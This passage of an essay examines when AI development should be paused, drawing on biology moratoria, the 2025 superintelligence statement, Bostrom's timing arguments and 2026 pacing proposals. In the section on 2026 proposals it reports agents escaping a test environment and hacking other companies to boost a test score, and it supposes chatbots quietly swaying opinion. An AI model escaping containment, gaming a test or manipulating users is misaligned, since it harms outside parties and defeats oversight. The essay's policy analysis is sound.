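A pause therefore needs a plan for learning, which distrust alone does not provide. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A company can learn from a poll that 60% of people distrust it, but not which experiment to run. If it asks those people why, some may name a danger it has not tested for, which it could then investigate during the pause.

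Sometimes the only way to learn about a project is to begin it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They thought such cases were unusual in environmental policy, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. AI developers face both situations. They can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, but they may not learn how millions of people will use it until it is widely released. A release to a few hundred customers is like an exploratory well, as long as those customers can't cause the full harm by themselves.

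Irreversibility doesn't rule out an action. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's view that it only reduces the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where governments that delay unrecoverable spending would allow irreversible warming.

Even weak evidence about a developer matters more when the possible loss is large. In the earlier example, distrust from a discerning public raised the chance of serious harm from 4.4% to 7.1%. With a possible loss of 1,000, that lowers the value of deploying now from about 52 to 22. If the developer could limit the loss to 50, the value would fall only from about 93 to 89. A regulator could reasonably ignore a poll about a photo editor but order further tests if the same poll result concerned a model that might help terrorists. But distrust is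 useful evidence only if the public can tell good developers from bad, and few people can judge how well a company guards against biological weapons.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped work because they feared a disaster that might spread beyond the laboratory.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | New US government funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious |
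| Who stopped it | The scientists themselves | The White House |
| When | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| What people did meanwhile | Prepared a conference on how to contain the risks | Commissioned a study of risks and benefits and held public meetings |
| How it ended | Most of the work resumed under agreed precautions | The government set up a special review for such projects |

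In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment and not to do the most dangerous ones. For many experiments they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

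The weakened bacteria capped the possible loss, as in the last row of the table on delays. Because any that escaped would die, scientists could learn by doing the experiments. Over the next few years they found less danger than they had feared, and officials relaxed the rules.

The scientists at Asilomar did not ask the public for permission. They chose the agenda themselves and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments there and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in early 1977. Unlike most people who answer polls about AI, the residents had a definite question, access to experts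 on both sides and the power to recommend against the research.

The gain-of-function pause followed a series of accidents in American government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. Supporters said the research could show which viruses were close to causing a pandemic, while critics answered that a single escape could start one. The government paid for a long study of the risks and benefits, but it could not settle the main question because reliable data on how often laboratories have accidents were too scarce. After three years, officials lifted the pause and set up a panel to review proposals. Critics complained that the panel worked largely in secret, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered new limits on funding.

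The pause produced a procedure but little knowledge. It also covered only American government funding, so privately funded or foreign scientists could continue. Berg's request reached nearly everyone because few laboratories could then do the work, most depended on public grants, and none had a product on sale. AI developers, by contrast, have investors and customers and are competing with one another.

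### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (reproduced on a forum that day by plex, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and only with "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

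Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description covers the condition about science but omits the one about the public. The proposal is still a moratorium, and it covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not build such a system even for its own use.

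The institute released an American poll at the same time. In its summary, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Another version of the summary, which a reader quoted under plex's post, has "until it is proven" in place of scientific agreement and describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". If respondents saw that wording, the low support for the status quo is unsurprising. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but he counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people who had no opinion.

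The institute campaigns for the prohibition, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. But the general finding is believable because other pollsters have also found that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly.

The 64% endorsed waiting for evidence of safety. This supports the condition about science, but it doesn't show that people also want the public to have a veto. They may be quite willing to see superintelligence built once there is evidence that it is safe.

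Public buy-in would matter even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, except to someone who worried only about accidents and trusted the scientists. A perfectly controllable system can still do what a few executives want. The institute's concerns include lost jobs, lost freedoms and the erosion of human dignity, and scientists have no special authority to decide whether those are worth accepting. They would also never agree that the risk was zero. If they put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, somebody would still have to decide whether the benefits justified it. Many leading experts also work for the companies, so the public might have reason to doubt the consensus.

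The condition is as vague as the "broad societal consensus" that scientists required for heritable genome editing, and for the same reasons. An opinion poll would be a dangerous way to measure it. Suppose that 58% of people support lifting the prohibition and the threshold is 60%. A random poll of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold by chance. If the poll is repeated every month, there is a 72% chance that at least one reaches it within a year. A developer that acts on that poll may not be able to undo what it has built if people change their minds the next month.

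A better measure would require support to last. For instance, governments could require two votes in each country's legislature, a year apart, with a citizens' assembly before each. That would still leave out people whose governments don't represent them, and it would let a few reluctant countries delay everyone else.

Companies could also manufacture buy-in. They can already pay for national advertising campaigns, and hundreds of millions of people talk to their chatbots, which could describe superintelligence favorably without anyone noticing. Opponents could manufacture resistance too, though with less money. The signatories' wording gives some protection because it requires both conditions, so the prohibition would remain if a campaign won over 90% of the public but scientists still thought superintelligence unsafe.

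### The case against waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI system might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette because people are already going to die.

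His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and would live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

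These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. He finds that an early launch is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after a system is finished, when they can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to build quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

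Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because the developer can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. He says their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His argument for speed therefore includes a pause with a plan for learning, much like the pause supported by option value.

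By a rough estimate, a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. At 170,000 deaths a day, delaying superintelligence by a year would mean at most 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives on average, which is enough to justify the delay, but lowering it only to 9.5% would save 41 million, which is not. The estimate favours haste because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, and because it ignores the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

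Bostrom also leaves out future generations, counting only the interests of people alive now. In a note on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone judging the best overall date for superintelligence would have to consider other important factors. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom is 58, so he stands to lose more from delay than most people, but he still calls the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

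The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which matters for public permission. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a developer that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom had refused it. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people can more easily wait. He also observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Even if a person is wrong to refuse a gamble that favours her, a company isn't entitled to take it for her.

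A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, and several bear on distrust:

- If people pause too early and learn nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Regulators may produce "safety theater", with forms to fill in and no reduction in danger.
- Developers may keep buying computers during the pause, then make a sudden and riskier leap when it ends.
- A short pause may turn into a permanent ban, so that the benefits never come.

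A government that paused AI only to calm an angry public would be especially exposed to the first two.

One argument against holding back is that users would switch to less careful rivals. When the harm could be catastrophic, counting those users no longer helps, because a rival's disaster could kill people who used neither product. The developer has to ask whether holding back makes a disaster by anyone less likely. It might reduce the risk by slowing the race, or increase it by letting a more reckless company take the lead.

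### When the most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related danger in 2016, which they called the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Each of them has to decide whether to publish the details, which become public if even one of them does. The group's decision therefore falls to whichever scientist is most optimistic about publishing, who is also the most likely to have misjudged it.

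The same applies to AI developers with similar systems. Suppose that a release would be disastrous, but each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or dishonest. The problem is worst when the harm can't be undone, because the more cautious developers can't correct the mistake.

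Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that developers could share their evidence before anyone acts, assume that an unusually optimistic judgement is probably wrong, or leave the decision to a group. If the developers' mistakes are independent, requiring approval from three of the five would reduce the chance of a wrong release from 41% to less than 1%. But if all five rely on the same flawed test, they will probably all be wrong, which is a reason to include people from outside the industry.

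The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of 20 countries could block a safe release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 88%. Requiring near-unanimous public support creates the same problem, so it is better to require a large majority than a consensus.

### The proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that Altman later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. A rule that applied only to deployment would not have covered these agents or the one in the Medicare breach.

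A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, and were not asking for an immediate one. Willison counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In terms of option value, the signatories wanted to create the option to wait, which did not yet exist because there was no way to make everyone wait.

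In September the legislators behind three state laws on AI safety, in a call published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing immediately. Amodei made his own proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

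1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Time for such research is the right kind of reason for a delay, though Amodei runs one of the companies that would decide whether the research had succeeded.

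In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and letting the government block training as well as releases. OpenAI's leaders published a memo the same day supporting shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become.

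Anthropic had already slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says the leaders in the race are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant delay. The 14-day wait may be too short to find a serious fault, and Amodei presents it as an experiment.

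David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has objected to both essays. In September he told the companies to slow down but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said that because they were the frontier, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He saw no need to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", or to replace product liability with official approval. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). After the November essay he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while firms that make small custom models can't.

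Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, as Anthropic did for six weeks. His point about fixed costs is also sound, though legislators could address much of it by exempting small developers. The difficulty, as VandeHei and Allen note, is that safety campaigners also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

His alternative, product liability, works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss from liability is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the release would earn $50 billion, the company gains on average by going ahead, although everyone else loses far more. The worst disasters might also leave no courts to hear the claims.

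Voluntary restraint also does not solve the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic can hold back its own model, but it cannot stop a company that thinks the danger is smaller from releasing one. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In early December, VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a further objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from a rule that slows everyone down. This possible gain is a reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the danger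 is invented.

The public has only a small part in these plans. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. His five principles for legislation don't cover how society would have that say, except through the elected legislators who would pass the law.

### Why trust is not a licence

High trust can't settle whether to release a dangerous system any more than low trust can. In the earlier example, a developer that had won the trust of a discerning public still had about a 10% chance of being untrustworthy, and its release had a 2.8% chance of doing serious harm. If a safe release gains 100 and a harmful one loses 1,000, deploying now has an expected value of about 69. A delay that reduced the benefit by 10 but revealed whether the release would do serious harm would raise the expected value to about 87.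 On those figures, such a delay is better than deploying now whenever the chance of serious harm is above roughly 1%.

People also tend to trust a developer because of products they have used, such as a chatbot that drafts their letters without mistakes, but they learn little from those products about whether the developer's next model could help someone start an epidemic. Even a sincere and careful company can be wrong about a system that nobody has built before, and its good reputation may lead regulators to check it less closely. If the danger is catastrophic, Anthropic should have to pass the same tests as OpenAI before a release, although its reputation is 53 places higher in the Axios ranking.
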